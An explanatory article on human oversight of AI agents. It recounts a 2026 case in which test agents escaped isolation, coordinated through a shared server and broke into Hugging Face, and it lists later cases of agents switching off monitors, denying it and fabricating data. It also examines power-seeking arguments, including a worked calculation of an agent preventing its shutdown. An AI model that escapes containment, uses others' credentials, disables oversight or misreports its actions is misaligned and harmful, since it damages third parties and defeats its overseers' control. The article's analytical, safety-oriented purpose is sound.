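# Human oversight of highly capable AI agents that can regain network access and act on their own judgement

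## What a networked AI agent is and what overseeing it means

An AI agent is an AI model that someone has given tools and a goal, and that chooses and takes its own steps towards that goal. Human oversight of an agent means that people watch, understand and judge what it does, and have the authority to intervene. Agents are harder to oversee than ordinary software, which follows steps that a programmer wrote in advance. Anyone who wants to know what a payroll program will do next month can, in principle, read the code. An agent works out its steps as it goes, so the people overseeing it learn of each one when it happens or some time later.

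That delay matters most when the agent can reach other people's computers. In July 2026, OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, was testing agents behind network restrictions when they got past the restrictions and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. People directed none of the individual steps, according to *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control* (2026), a brief by the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, whose 40 experts the UN General Assembly appointed. Researchers and developers disagree about whether and how people can keep control of such agents.

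### How an agent works

The language model at the centre of an agent produces text, and an ordinary program around it turns some of that text into action. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, gives the example of a user who asks for a report on how people in the United States use generative AI. The program passes the request to the model with a list of tools, which might include a web search and a place to run code. The model writes out some reasoning about what to do, called its chain of thought, and then a request to use a tool, such as a search for recent surveys. The program runs the search and adds the results to the model's input, and the model reasons again and requests another tool. The cycle repeats until the model produces a finished answer or someone stops it. A long task can take hundreds of turns,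 and an early mistake can spoil everything after it because each turn starts from the results of the ones before.

Agents learn to work this way in training. Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award laureate and co-chair of the UN panel, describes two stages in *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* (2026). A model first learns to imitate a vast amount of human writing. Developers then train it by trial and error, adjusting the model so that behaviour they judge good becomes more likely. This second stage includes practice with software tools on real tasks. Bengio cautions that saying an agent "seeks" or "tries" something is shorthand for a mechanism, like saying that a plant seeks sunlight, and implies nothing about consciousness.

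Agents rarely run alone. A trained model is a set of numbers called weights, and anyone who has them can run as many copies as their computers can handle. Operators run several agents to divide up a large job, and testers do so because a model can behave differently each time, so they learn little from a single run. Agents also manage other agents, as the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) notes in its *Preliminary Report*. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* gives the example of a chatbot that passes a medical question to a second agent with specialist knowledge, which makes the chatbot the second agent's "user". Agents running at the same time form a group if they can affect or communicate with one another, even if this happens only through a folder they can all write to and nobody intended it.

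### What "cut off" can mean

To test an agent safely, developers put it in a sandbox, a computing environment meant to isolate it from other systems. Mollick (2026) writes in *Agency and Agents* that in tests of hacking ability, each agent usually gets a separate sandbox, with no access to the internet or to the other agents.

What an agent can do beyond its sandbox depends on its network access and its credentials. Network access lets its computer exchange data with others, and a credential is a password, key or token that lets its holder use a system. With network access alone, an agent can still use the many internet systems that require no credential. Without network access, it can't use a credential for any system outside the sandbox. Security engineers therefore try to limit both under the rule of least privilege, which gives a user or program only the access its task needs. The passages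 of the UN panel's brief quoted in Common Dreams' *After OpenAI Cyberattack, UN Panel Warns Current Guardrails Are 'Unraveling'* list network isolation and credential handling among the layers that failed in July.

The phrase "cut off from the internet" covers arrangements of very different strength. In the strictest, the sandbox has no connection over which data could reach an outside network, directly or through another machine. In a looser arrangement, the operator leaves a connection in place but filters it, letting some traffic through and blocking the rest, so that the agent can, for instance, fetch software from one approved address. The agent's isolation then depends on the quality of the filter and on what the approved service can itself reach. In the loosest, the connection works, but the operator has told the agent not to use it or to use it only for certain purposes, so the only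 barrier is the agent's disposition to comply.

A test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates AI models, came close to the case where only instructions limit what an agent does online. Agents took unsanctioned actions on the live internet in 10 of 122 runs, according to Eurasia Review's *How We Will Know We Have Lost Control Of AI* (2026), an opinion piece on military uses of AI. Those agents had no barrier to break, because the institute had deliberately given them internet access, with limits on how they should use it. The developers' own filters against hacking were off, so the figure does not give a rate for products on sale, and the institute found no resulting harm in the outside world.

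Strict isolation would avoid all this, but operators seldom choose it because an agent needs tools to be useful, and many of those tools run on other computers. The agent writing the report on generative AI has to search the web. An agent that writes software needs libraries of existing code, which are usually stored on outside servers. The model itself often runs on specialised machines elsewhere, so text has to travel between them and the sandbox at every turn of the cycle. The finished work also has to leave the sandbox so that a person or a scoring program can examine it. An operator can copy some of the material into the sandbox beforehand, but this takes labour and makes the setting less realistic. It also requires the operator to work out what the agent will need, which is part of the work the agent was supposed to save.

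### Five levels of autonomy

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* distinguishes between limiting an agent by taking away tools and limiting it by making it consult people. It defines autonomy as the extent to which developers design an agent to operate without its user's involvement. An agent whose only tool is a calculator can do very little, but it is highly autonomous if it runs all day with nobody watching, whereas an agent with a dozen tools may check with its user before using any of them. The essay describes five levels of autonomy, each named after the role left to the user.

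When the user acts as operator, the user does the work and the agent assists. For example, a user writing a report decides to begin with published surveys and opens a search engine, and the agent suggests queries. When the user marks an unfamiliar concept, the agent looks up literature on it. The agent doesn't act on its own suggestions until the user approves them.

A collaborator shares the work with the agent. The agent drafts a plan and the user edits it, assigning the reading and summarising to the agent and keeping the data analysis. When the agent finds an article behind a paywall, it tells the user, who decides to skip it. If the agent starts repeating the same steps or citing works that do not exist, the user can immediately take over its part.

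The user may lose that option as a consultant. The agent now plans and produces the whole report, and asks the user which parts of the literature deserve more attention and whether its references look reliable. The user can comment, pause the work and ask the agent to redo a step, but can influence the result only through such requests.

The agent contacts an approver when it is stuck or needs sign-off. It shows the approver its plan but does not ask for comments. It chooses sources and datasets on its own, requests a password when it reaches a login screen, and asks the approver to confirm a format it has already selected before it starts writing up.

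A user acting as an observer receives a finished report. While the agent works, the user can read a log of its activity and shut everything off with an emergency switch, but has no other way to influence it. When an agent at this level meets an obstacle, it keeps trying other approaches until one works.

The model, the tools and the request are the same in all five versions, which illustrates the essay's main point that a developer can build a very capable agent and still have it ask before every step. This seems right as a claim about design, but the levels describe what the developer intended, and an agent can depart from that. If an agent designed to ask for help at a login screen finds its own way past instead, its approver has become an observer without anyone deciding on the change. The essay raises related worries, including that bored users approve whatever appears in front of them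 and that an agent may misjudge which actions are serious enough to need approval. It also makes a case for observer-level agents in closed environments, where their actions cannot affect the outside world, but that case depends on how well the sandbox contains them.

### Oversight, control and the loop

Another objection to schemes of levels is that they focus on who decides and who acts, and tend to neglect whether the person understands the situation well enough to do either. Manheim and Homewood (2025) make this point in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, where they also distinguish control from oversight, two terms that writers on AI policy often conflate. From the literature on company boards, they take a definition of control as the capacity to "initiate, constrain, circumscribe, or terminate action", and one of oversight as watching over what others do without doing it oneself. Their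 own distinction is based largely on timing. Control works before or during an operation and prevents failures, while oversight works through policy or after the event and often serves to detect failures and get them repaired.

For agents, it is useful to distinguish oversight, which involves judging what an agent is doing, from control, which is the practical power to limit, redirect or stop it. A person can have oversight without control. Manheim and Homewood mention the speedometer as an instrument that helps a driver oversee a car, but a driver with a speedometer and no brakes can see the car's speed without being able to reduce it. Manheim and Homewood therefore conclude that any oversight meant to prevent harm needs some form of control behind it. A person can also have control without oversight. For example, an employee may be able to unplug a server but not know when to do so, because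 they cannot tell from its records whether anything is wrong.

Two arrangements for combining them recur throughout the debate. With a human in the loop, an action waits for a person's approval. With a human on the loop, the agent acts while a person watches and can step in. In the report example, a user who must approve each login is in the loop, and a user who follows the log and can switch the agent off is on it. If the user does nothing, perhaps because they have fallen asleep, the work stops in the first arrangement but continues in the second.

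Neither arrangement guarantees much by itself. Manheim and Homewood warn that organisations sometimes put a person in the loop merely to satisfy a requirement, in a process that leaves no room for that person's judgement. Live supervision works only if the supervisor understands what the system is doing and can act before the damage occurs. Manheim and Homewood argue that it means little when a language model changes the code of a complex system, because even the system's developers often do not understand what a change will do.

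### Loss of control

*Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the press release for a brief by the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, defines loss of control as a situation in which people can no longer "reliably direct, constrain or stop" an AI system that acts on its own. The word "reliably" matters because people did stop the agents in July, but the panel holds that this does not ensure they could stop the next, more capable ones.

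Others define loss of control differently. Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’* (2026) reports that Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, has said that "significant loss of control events" are already happening, and that he counts the July incident among them. The Eurasia Review piece proposes a narrower test for a single operation, under which control has failed when the accountable people cannot prevent, interrupt or contain serious unauthorised actions in the time the operation allows, whatever the machine may have "intended". By that test, control probably did not fail in the British evaluation, since staff ended the runs and isolated the machines within an hour of detecting unusual data transfers. The House of Lords Library, a research service of the UK Parliament, records that experts disagree about when, if ever, AI systems that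 actively undermine human control will become a significant risk. Some of that disagreement is about evidence, but some must come from using "loss of control" both for a short-lived incident in a data centre and for a system that nobody can ever bring back under control.

In the press release from the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, Bengio says control is at risk when an agent has a misaligned goal, is capable enough to pursue it, and operates in an environment that lets it do so. In testimony to the US Senate before the incident, Bengio (2023) had already listed misalignment, a system's intellectual power, the scope of its actions and who has access to powerful AI among the factors governments should address.

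A misaligned goal is one that differs from what the developer or user intended. It is a different problem from a mistake caused by lack of knowledge, which a system usually makes less often as it becomes more competent. If a system's steps consistently serve an unintended goal, greater competence makes matters worse because the system gets better at pursuing that goal, as the UN brief argues in the passages that Common Dreams quotes.

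The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI cites a finding that the length of certain software tasks that leading AI systems can complete doubles every four to seven months. The panel also reports that on one set of AI research tasks, agents outperform human researchers when the work takes up to two hours but succeed less often when it takes eight. It considers this result a lower bound on current ability because models have improved since, but it still lists complex or multi-step projects among the limitations of AI.

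The environment includes the routes and credentials within an agent's reach, and the people and programs watching it. Developers can address any of the three conditions. They can work on the goal, for instance by making agents corrigible, which means disposed to accept correction, retraining and shutdown by the people responsible. They can limit capability by declining to build the most capable agents. Or they can change the environment by narrowing what agents may reach or by having people approve and supervise agents' actions. The conditions affect one another, because a sufficiently capable agent may find a route or credential that its operators did not know was available, which would let it do things they believed the environment prevented.

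## What happened when isolated agents regained internet access in 2026

Most of what outsiders know about the July incident comes from two reports published on 26 August 2026. OpenAI wrote one, and staff of METR and Redwood Research, two independent research organisations, wrote the other. They are 37 and 91 pages long, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). The outside researchers studied the agents' behaviour, almost all of it from 7 to 13 July. Only OpenAI has described what its staff saw and decided, and the outside researchers did not check that part of its account.

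### Warnings in May and June

The agents began leaving messages for one another because some of them had tasks they could not complete. OpenAI dates the first message to 12 May, when an agent in a training run needed a protein database file it could not reach. The agent left a note asking for the file. It left the note on an internal server that OpenAI had set up so that agents could fetch software packages without contacting the internet themselves. The agents did not have to break anything to leave notes there, because their shared credential for the server already let them write files that other agents could read. The next day, other agents found such notes and added their own, creating a message board that nobody at OpenAI had planned.

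By 26 May, agents had found a way through the server to the internet, partly by using information from the board. Around the same time, an internal team at OpenAI noticed an agent using the board and also noticed internet access that the rules did not allow. OpenAI does not say what the team did next. About six weeks before the attack, the team had seen both of the things that mattered most in July, agents talking to one another and agents getting online.

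OpenAI had other evidence that week of agents misbehaving online. Financial Express' *Self-generated prompts & deception* lists six cases that the company made public in September, several of which it had discovered on 25 May. In one, a model answering a routine question about earnings in a California county used an exposed credential without authorisation, failed to get the figures and made some up. In another, a model had the right answer to a question about lakes but uploaded a file to the internet so that it could cite the file as a source. These cases were minor compared with what followed and didn't involve agents escaping from isolation, but they show that OpenAI knew by late May that its models would use other people's credentials and publish things online to finish a task.

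The next warning came on 27 June, when OpenAI's security monitoring raised an alert about scanning inside the research network. Responders traced it to ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability in which each agent has to break into an assigned piece of software and retrieve a hidden string as proof. Agents taking the test had gained administrator rights over the package server the day before, and responders worked out that the agents were using it as a message board and as a route to other systems. The on-call staff nevertheless advised that the evaluation did not need to stop.

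OpenAI gives no reason for this advice. Perhaps the alert looked like normal test activity, since agents in a hacking test are supposed to scan and probe, which makes an intrusion alarm hard to interpret. But nobody had assigned the package server to the agents as a target, and the responders knew what the agents were doing with it.

### The outage and the restart

The agents kept using the server so heavily that it stopped working late on 4 July. On 5 July the monitoring systems raised another alert, and this time responders found an unauthorised user account, altered settings and other signs of an administrator-level takeover. They took the server offline, preserved its storage and revoked the agents' credentials. By 6 July OpenAI had a rebuilt server running, had removed the shared credential from new work, had blocked the known vulnerable paths and had reported the flaw to the server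 software's maker. The hacking evaluations resumed on 7 July.

The server repair was quick and competent, but the same models went back to the same test. OpenAI concedes that the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not know about the message board at the time and did not see the significance of agents communicating. Responders had identified the board on 27 June, eight days before the repairs began, but this information had not reached those leaders.

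The restart was also riskier than it looked because rebuilding the server could not undo what one of the models had learned in training. Most of the activity in July came from this model, an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent. Some of that training took place in the weeks when both the message board and the unintended internet access were available. OpenAI later found that the training had sometimes rewarded the model for probing and exploiting its surroundings, and that such probing became more common during at least one training run.

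### The intrusion

Agents reached a public website just after midnight on 8 July (all times here are UTC), within about a day of the restart. They had a new message board by that afternoon. Over the following day they found wider routes to the internet through flaws OpenAI had not known about.

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, running on several models, and intended to keep them all isolated from each other. About 1,200 of them, mostly agents with impossible tasks, used the main message board, and they exchanged over 70,000 messages and files there by the end of 13 July. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI describes the attack as an attempt to cheat by finding solutions online, while Wijk and colleagues think the agents mainly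 hoped to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked.

On 10 July an agent found 14 working credentials of Hugging Face users in a public dataset and posted them on the board. Early the next morning agents obtained credentials belonging to Hugging Face itself, and at 16:07 they first ran their own commands on one of its machines. OpenAI says that less than 13 hours later they had administrator-level access across several clusters, the groups of machines that run Hugging Face's services.

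By 13 July the agents had run code on 41 of the servers that handle datasets for Hugging Face's users and had taken full control of at least one machine. They had downloaded four private code repositories and collected credentials for the company's private network, cloud accounts, source code and internal messaging. Sài Gòn Giải Phóng's *Bang California kiện OpenAI vì vi phạm an ninh mạng* reports that Hugging Face has confirmed that they also accessed five customer datasets, and that its other models, applications and software packages were unaffected. Agents also stored files in a user's account at a company OpenAI does not name, and took over a customer's program at Modal, a cloud computing firm. Abdullahi's *Rogue OpenAI Agent Hit More Than One Target, New Disclosures Show* (2026) reports that by 30 July OpenAI had disclosed that agents accessed four public services besides Hugging Face.

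The agents drafted a change to Hugging Face's private source code, but it never reached the live service. Inside OpenAI, they planted altered software where other tests could have picked it up and run it. The company found no evidence that any test did. Both actions help show what the agents were able and disposed to do, but the damage at Hugging Face consists of the access, the copied data and the stolen credentials.

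OpenAI did not stop the attack, because nobody there had noticed it. The attack wound down after a large share of the agents' runs ended early on 12 July. Wijk and colleagues could not establish why so many runs ended then.

### Detection and containment

Hugging Face announced on 16 July that it had suffered a security incident. OpenAI contacted the company the next day as a customer to ask whether the incident had affected OpenAI's data.

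The alert that finally led to a shutdown came at 12:03 on 19 July, after new activity inside OpenAI. Agents running on a different unreleased model had used material left from the earlier break-in to regain administrator access to the package server. Responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37, about five and a half hours after the alert. In the meantime, agents read 956 stored passwords, keys and other secrets, including some for the security monitoring tool, and took full control of a machine the server ran on. They also set up connections that may have exposed a limited part of OpenAI's internal systems to the internet. One agent solved its assigned hacking task three minutes before the shutdown began. OpenAI says the incident did not affect its customers' data or its products.

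OpenAI staff did not know that Hugging Face was involved until 20 July, when they found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' stored files and contacted the company. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials in its own response, and its investigators had found the name of OpenAI's server. Also on 20 July, OpenAI's responders removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created and disabled 311 storage areas that agents had used as message boards. They blocked ExploitGym from running and initially cut off all outbound network access for the agents' research environment. OpenAI told the public about the incident on 21 July. By 23 July it reported that it had shut down all work with the family of models responsible, but it found and shut down one more version on 29 July.

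When the alert came, the agents had been reaching the internet for 11 days, and the intrusion at Hugging Face had begun eight days earlier. The alert came from a tool that monitors for signs of a break-in. Nobody was reading the agents' messages or reasoning as they worked, although the agents described the attack in plain language in both.

### The safeguards that were off

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the models as "operating under reduced safeguards". They lacked three protections that customers' agents normally have: filters that block requests and answers involving dangerous hacking, the standing instructions OpenAI gives its commercial coding agents to stay within bounds, and an automatic reviewer, which is a second model that checks risky actions before an agent takes them.

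OpenAI had deliberately switched the filters off. If a filter stops a model from hacking, the model will do badly on a hacking test however capable it is, and the company would then underestimate the protections needed before release. This is a good reason, but it means the most dangerous tests will often run with the fewest restrictions on what a model may attempt, so the isolation around the test has to make up for the missing restrictions.

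The argument is less convincing for the other protections. In experiments after the incident, OpenAI found that agents' tendency to compromise systems outside their task could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with the instructions and surrounding software of its commercial products. The automatic reviewer would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run the company tested. These are the company's own preliminary results on an incident it already understood, so they may well overstate the safeguards' effectiveness, but an effect that large would probably remain even if it were considerably overstated.

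OpenAI also had monitors that read a model's chain of thought, but it had used them mainly on agents that write code for its staff, and much less on research tests. It now says that the current version of its monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before agents breached Hugging Face. These monitors flag behaviour without blocking it, so OpenAI could have used one during the test and still got an accurate score. The alert might not have prevented the attack, however. When staff received an alert on 27 June, they investigated it, correctly identified what the agents were doing and let the test continue.

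### What OpenAI could have acted on

OpenAI concedes that, with hindsight, "some early signals" in its report could have led to an earlier response, but it does not say which ones. The best candidate is the alert of 27 June, when the people whose job was to respond had most of the relevant facts. Stopping one evaluation then would have been a minor disruption compared with what happened two weeks later. The observation of 26 May came from a team that may have had no responsibility for security, and on 5 July responders did act, even if they treated the takeover as a server problem.

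OpenAI's main defence is that the incident arose from a rare combination of impossible tasks, persistent models and messages that drew other agents in. But OpenAI had deliberately trained its models to persist, and its staff had seen the messages at least twice. Impossible tasks are harder to spot in advance. ExploitGym's creators have said that some of its tasks may have no solution, and OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks. Those 198 account for 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board.

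On 16 November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the attack on Hugging Face, which his office calls "entirely foreseeable", according to Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports that the state alleges OpenAI ignored or missed signs of agents escaping before the attack. A company spokesperson replied that the suit singles OpenAI out over a problem every major AI laboratory has identified, according to the same report. The state wants a judge to order changes in how the company operates and make it give up any profits from the practices at issue, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). No court has yet ruled on the claims, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI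 as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*.

"Entirely" seems too strong. Nobody at OpenAI could have named the flaws that agents would find on 9 July, or predicted that Hugging Face would be the victim. But by 6 July the company had evidence that its agents would communicate without permission, take over the package server and use it to get online. Given that evidence, another escape was likely if the same models took the same test again.

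### Other cases in 2026

OpenAI told the attorney general's office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, according to the complaint, although IBTimes UK notes that these are the company's own reports and not separately confirmed attacks. The complaint says OpenAI made only 27 of them public, Sài Gòn Giải Phóng reports. In October, OpenAI disclosed four more cases, involving financial, medical and government data. It rated two new cases "critical" but had taken months to discover or disclose them, according to *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026).

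A company that searches its records will find more incidents, so these counts do not show that OpenAI's agents behave worse than its competitors'. Mint's *OpenAI Warns of Rogue AI Agents Targeting Over 100 Organisations* reports that OpenAI is searching about 50 petabytes of records, which it expects to take months, and has told more than a hundred organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026) notes that other companies have reported similar incidents since July.

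The cases also differ in what the agents had to overcome. Staff at the UK AI Security Institute had given their agents internet access, and OpenAI has acknowledged that some of its models also had access without ideal restrictions. Other agents got past technical limits. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* describes how an agent researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for the country's Medicare programme. Mediafax's *OpenAI suspendă activitățile de antrenare ale celor mai avansate modele AI* reports that on 20 September an agent trying to identify the author of a blog post got past the network restrictions that OpenAI had tightened after July.

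According to CBS News' *OpenAI reveals its agents accessed some U.S. government website data*, OpenAI disclosed in September that its agents had accessed some data on U.S. government websites that anyone may visit. Gândul's *Agenții AI ai OpenAI au scăpat de sub control* adds that some agents tried to get past protections on such sites, though the government data they accessed was public. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that agents filled a long-dormant German wiki for software developers with posts.

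| Case | Limit the agents faced | What they did | What people saw and did |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute test | Instructions only, on a live internet connection | Took unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs, with no outside harm found | Staff ended the runs within an hour of detecting unusual data transfers |
| Australian Medicare statistics portal, 19 June (local time) | The portal's own security, which one agent got past | Read non-public files and created a small test file; OpenAI found no access to patient records | OpenAI recorded the case by 12 August and emailed the agency on 10 September, as Information Age reports |
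| US government websites | Protections on some public sites, which agents tried to get past | Collected public data and republished some of it elsewhere | OpenAI disclosed the cases in September and notified dozens of organisations, as Gândul reports |
| German developer wiki | Few practical barriers to posting | Wrote about 17,000 posts | Outside researchers published the case on 4 September; OpenAI then admitted it had not disclosed it, as SiliconANGLE reports |
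| OpenAI training run, 20 September | Network restrictions, which one agent got past | Contacted a public chatbot | A monitor flagged it after about 15 minutes, but the run continued for about two and a half hours, as Mediafax reports |
| OpenAI coding jobs, 3 and 6 October | Monitoring, in software the agents had permission to change | One switched off security alerts; another removed its own monitor and denied it | OpenAI disclosed both on 20 October and had no satisfying explanation, as The Korea Times reports |

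These cases were all much smaller than the July attack, and in several the agents got nothing secret, but they show different weaknesses in oversight. In the Medicare case, OpenAI took almost two months to find what its agent had done and another month to report it. OpenAI's email then sat unread for almost 36 hours in an inbox that Information Age says the Australian agency keeps for security tips from the public, and the prime minister's office did not hear of it for nine days.

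On 20 September, a person began reviewing the alert three minutes after the monitor raised it, but the agent's run continued for more than two hours. Mediafax reports that OpenAI revised its procedures for intervening as a result. The company also found earlier cases in which agents had contacted outside services by the same route and the monitoring had underrated the severity of the alerts. Some of those agents had failed to find the information they sought, and OpenAI's process had treated this as evidence that they had never gained internet access.

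## The case that capable agents could escape control and should not be built yet

OpenAI might have prevented the July attack by acting on its own alerts, which makes the incident look like a failure of management. Some researchers think the problem runs deeper. In their view, an agent that is good at pursuing a goal will often gain by getting around the people who oversee it, and more capable agents will manage this more often. They conclude that developers should not yet build the most autonomous agents. Their argument has three premises and a conclusion:

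1. Training can give an agent a goal that differs from the one its developer intended.
2. Staying in operation, gaining access to more systems and avoiding correction all help with a wide range of goals.
3. A sufficiently capable agent can work out that these things would help with its own goal.
4. Such an agent may therefore evade control without any malice towards people.

### From an unintended goal to a loss of control

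Developers cannot write down everything they care about, so in training they reward something easier to measure. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, rejects the argument as a whole but accepts that this causes problems. For example, one simulated agent was rewarded for reducing the number of dry tomato plants it could see, and it learned to put a bucket over its head instead of watering them. A goal that works well in training can also work badly elsewhere. An agent that had learned to open chests with keys started collecting keys and ignoring the chests in places where keys were plentiful. Developers may miss such errors because large models are hard to interpret and because an agent may do better by concealing a goal they would object to.

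The second premise goes back at least to *The Basic AI Drives*, in which Omohundro (2008) argued that a harmless goal does not make a system harmless. He claimed that sufficiently advanced systems of any design will tend to improve themselves, protect themselves from harm and acquire resources unless someone explicitly counteracts these tendencies, which he called "drives". Philosophers now call the idea instrumental convergence. An instrumental goal is one that an agent pursues for the sake of another, and it is convergent if it serves a wide range of final goals.

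Staying in operation is the simplest example, since a switched-off robot cannot fetch the coffee. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, explains why an agent also has a reason to resist correction. If an agent's goal is to make as many paperclips as possible, and its developers change that goal to making as few as possible, there will probably be fewer paperclips. Preventing the change therefore serves the agent's present goal.

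The third premise is the easiest to accept for current agents. Anything that plans a long task has to account for what might interrupt it, and in July, agents worked out without human help that internet access might be useful in a hacking test.

### A worked example

Suppose that finishing a task is worth 1 to an agent and failing is worth 0, and that there is a 10% chance someone will stop the agent first. If it does nothing about this, its expected value, the average of the possible results weighted by their probabilities, is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.90. If it can prevent the stop with certainty, and doing so uses up 0.01 of that value, preventing it raises the expected value to 1 − 0.01 = 0.99.

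An agent that only maximises expected value will therefore prevent the stop. It does not need to value its own survival or be hostile to its operators. The task could be curing a disease or sorting invoices, because the calculation does not depend on what the task is. The chance of a stop can also be lower than 10%. If prevention subtracts 0.01 from the value achieved, the agent still does better by preventing the stop whenever that chance is above 1%.

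The same arithmetic shows what would remove the incentive.

| Change to the example | Expected value if the agent allows the stop | Expected value if it tries to prevent the stop |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.90 | 0.99 |
| Preventing a stop always carries a penalty of 0.20 | 0.90 | 0.79 |
| The same penalty, but people notice only one time in four | 0.90 | 0.94 |
| A stop is worth as much to the agent as finishing | 1.00 | 0.99 |
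| Attempts to prevent a stop succeed only one time in twenty | 0.90 | 0.895 |
| A rule excludes preventing a stop, whatever its value | 0.90 | Not available |

A penalty works if it outweighs the 0.09 that the agent would gain, but if it depends on people noticing, it has to be larger to make up for the times they don't. Giving the agent credit for a stop also works, but if the credit is worth more than finishing the task, the agent has a reason to provoke a stop. A rule works only if it covers every way of interfering that the agent can find. The agent could also treat an attempted stop as evidence that finishing would do harm, which is the idea behind the off-switch game.

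These changes could easily remove the incentive in theory, but most of them alter what the agent values, and if the first premise is right, training may not do that reliably. Penalising interference in training may teach an agent not to interfere, or only not to get caught. Making interference harder depends on security instead of the agent's goal, but the one-in-twenty success rate in the table will rise as agents become more capable, unless security improves too.

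### What the power-seeking theorem proves

The example assumes a particular agent with particular values. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) proves that most goals would produce a similar incentive in a certain kind of mathematical model.

The model is a Markov decision process with a finite number of states, actions that move the agent between them, and a reward for each state. A policy specifies an action for every state, and an optimal policy is one that no other policy outperforms. In the main illustration, the agent starts at a junction. One action takes it to a shutdown state that it can never leave, and others take it into a room on the left or the right, where it can still move around.

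Turner and colleagues define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals. They measure it by taking many possible reward functions and averaging how well the agent could do under each:

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[V\*(s, γ) − R(s)]

Here V\* is the most reward the agent can collect starting from state s. R(s) is the reward for s itself, which the formula subtracts because the agent is already there. E is the average over reward functions. The number γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count compared with immediate ones. The fraction at the front stops the total from growing without limit as γ approaches 1.

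If every reward is a random number between 0 and 1, the shutdown state has a power of 1/2, because the agent can only stay there and collect the same reward, and the average of one random draw is 1/2. In one state in the right-hand room, the agent can either stay or move next door and stay there. That state has a power of 2/3, the average of the better of two draws.

Turner and colleagues work out what "most" goals favour by taking a reward function and shuffling which states get which rewards. Suppose an agent cares about its average reward over a very long run and can settle permanently in shutdown or in any of nine other states. If the ten rewards are all different, shutdown gets the highest reward in only a tenth of the shuffles, so the optimal policy avoids it in the other nine-tenths. More generally, if one set of long-run options contains a copy of another, at least as many shuffles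 favour the larger set. Turner and colleagues apply this to the video game Pac-Man without its usual score and find that most reward functions favour staying alive.

These results depend on strong assumptions. The agent must act optimally, which real agents rarely do, and must always know which state it is in. The environment must have certain symmetries, and the result about shutdown applies to agents that care about the very long run. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) later dropped the requirement of optimal behaviour. It covers many ways of making decisions, provided that changing a setting can redirect the decision-maker from one outcome to another.

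For trained agents, the most important assumption is that every shuffle counts equally. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that designers usually try to choose a good reward function, so we should not expect an arbitrary one. They also say they do not yet know when power-seeking would lead an agent to disempower others. They conjecture that agents would accumulate resources at others' expense, but the theorem does not establish this.

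### Do these tendencies follow from having goals?

Thorstad objects that even if power would help an agent, it does not follow that the agent will seek it. Money would help him with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. The claim that an agent will seek enough power to disempower humanity permanently is stronger still, and Thorstad finds no good argument for it.

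Gallow adds in *Instrumental Divergence* that pursuing resources can require an agent to give up other things it values. Being a billionaire would be useful to him, but he doesn't value the money more than the time it would take to get it. An agent whose only goal is to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible would fail at that goal if it paused to gather resources. The worked example set the cost of preventing a stop at only 0.01. That cost depends on what the agent values, so setting it low assumes something about the agent's goals, even though the example was supposed to work for almost any goal.

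Gallow then tests the idea. He imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia, picks her desires at random from all possible desires, and asks which choices would be rational for her. In a one-off choice between two actions, random desires are exactly as likely to favour one as the other. With more options, or with choices that lead to further choices, he finds that Sia is biased towards actions that leave less to chance, towards keeping her present desires in many situations, and towards choices that allow more choices later.

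The last of these applies when Sia can take a prize today or wait and choose from many later ones. Today's prize has an even chance of being better than any particular later prize, but a poor chance of being better than all of them, so she will probably wait. Gallow shows that this is not a drive to survive. Suppose Sia can either take a safe option that ends the game or play Russian roulette and, if she lives, face the same choice again. Playing leads to more possible choices, so random desires tend to favour playing. He also warns against reading "more likely" as "likely". People asked for a number up to a billion are more likely to pick 500,000,000 than 456,034, but very unlikely to pick either.

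Thorstad mainly objects to the theorem because we learn little about an agent by shuffling its rewards. In his example, he values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping those numbers would make him a robber, but it doesn't follow that he could easily have been one. If he adds blackmail and murder to the list, many more shuffles favour crime, but he is no more likely to commit one.

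He makes a related point by replacing the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states in which an agent could count sheep forever. By the theorem's method of counting, most reward functions would now favour entering Dreamland and staying there. If agents would do that, developers could easily make them safe. If a sophisticated agent would instead recognise that all those states are much the same, counting states is a poor way to predict its behaviour.

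This seems right, and it seriously weakens the theorem as a prediction. Developers do not pick goals at random, and training can make an agent more or less inclined to evade control, depending on what the training rewards. The most active model in July had gone through training that sometimes rewarded it for probing its surroundings, which is better evidence about that model than any count of possible goals.

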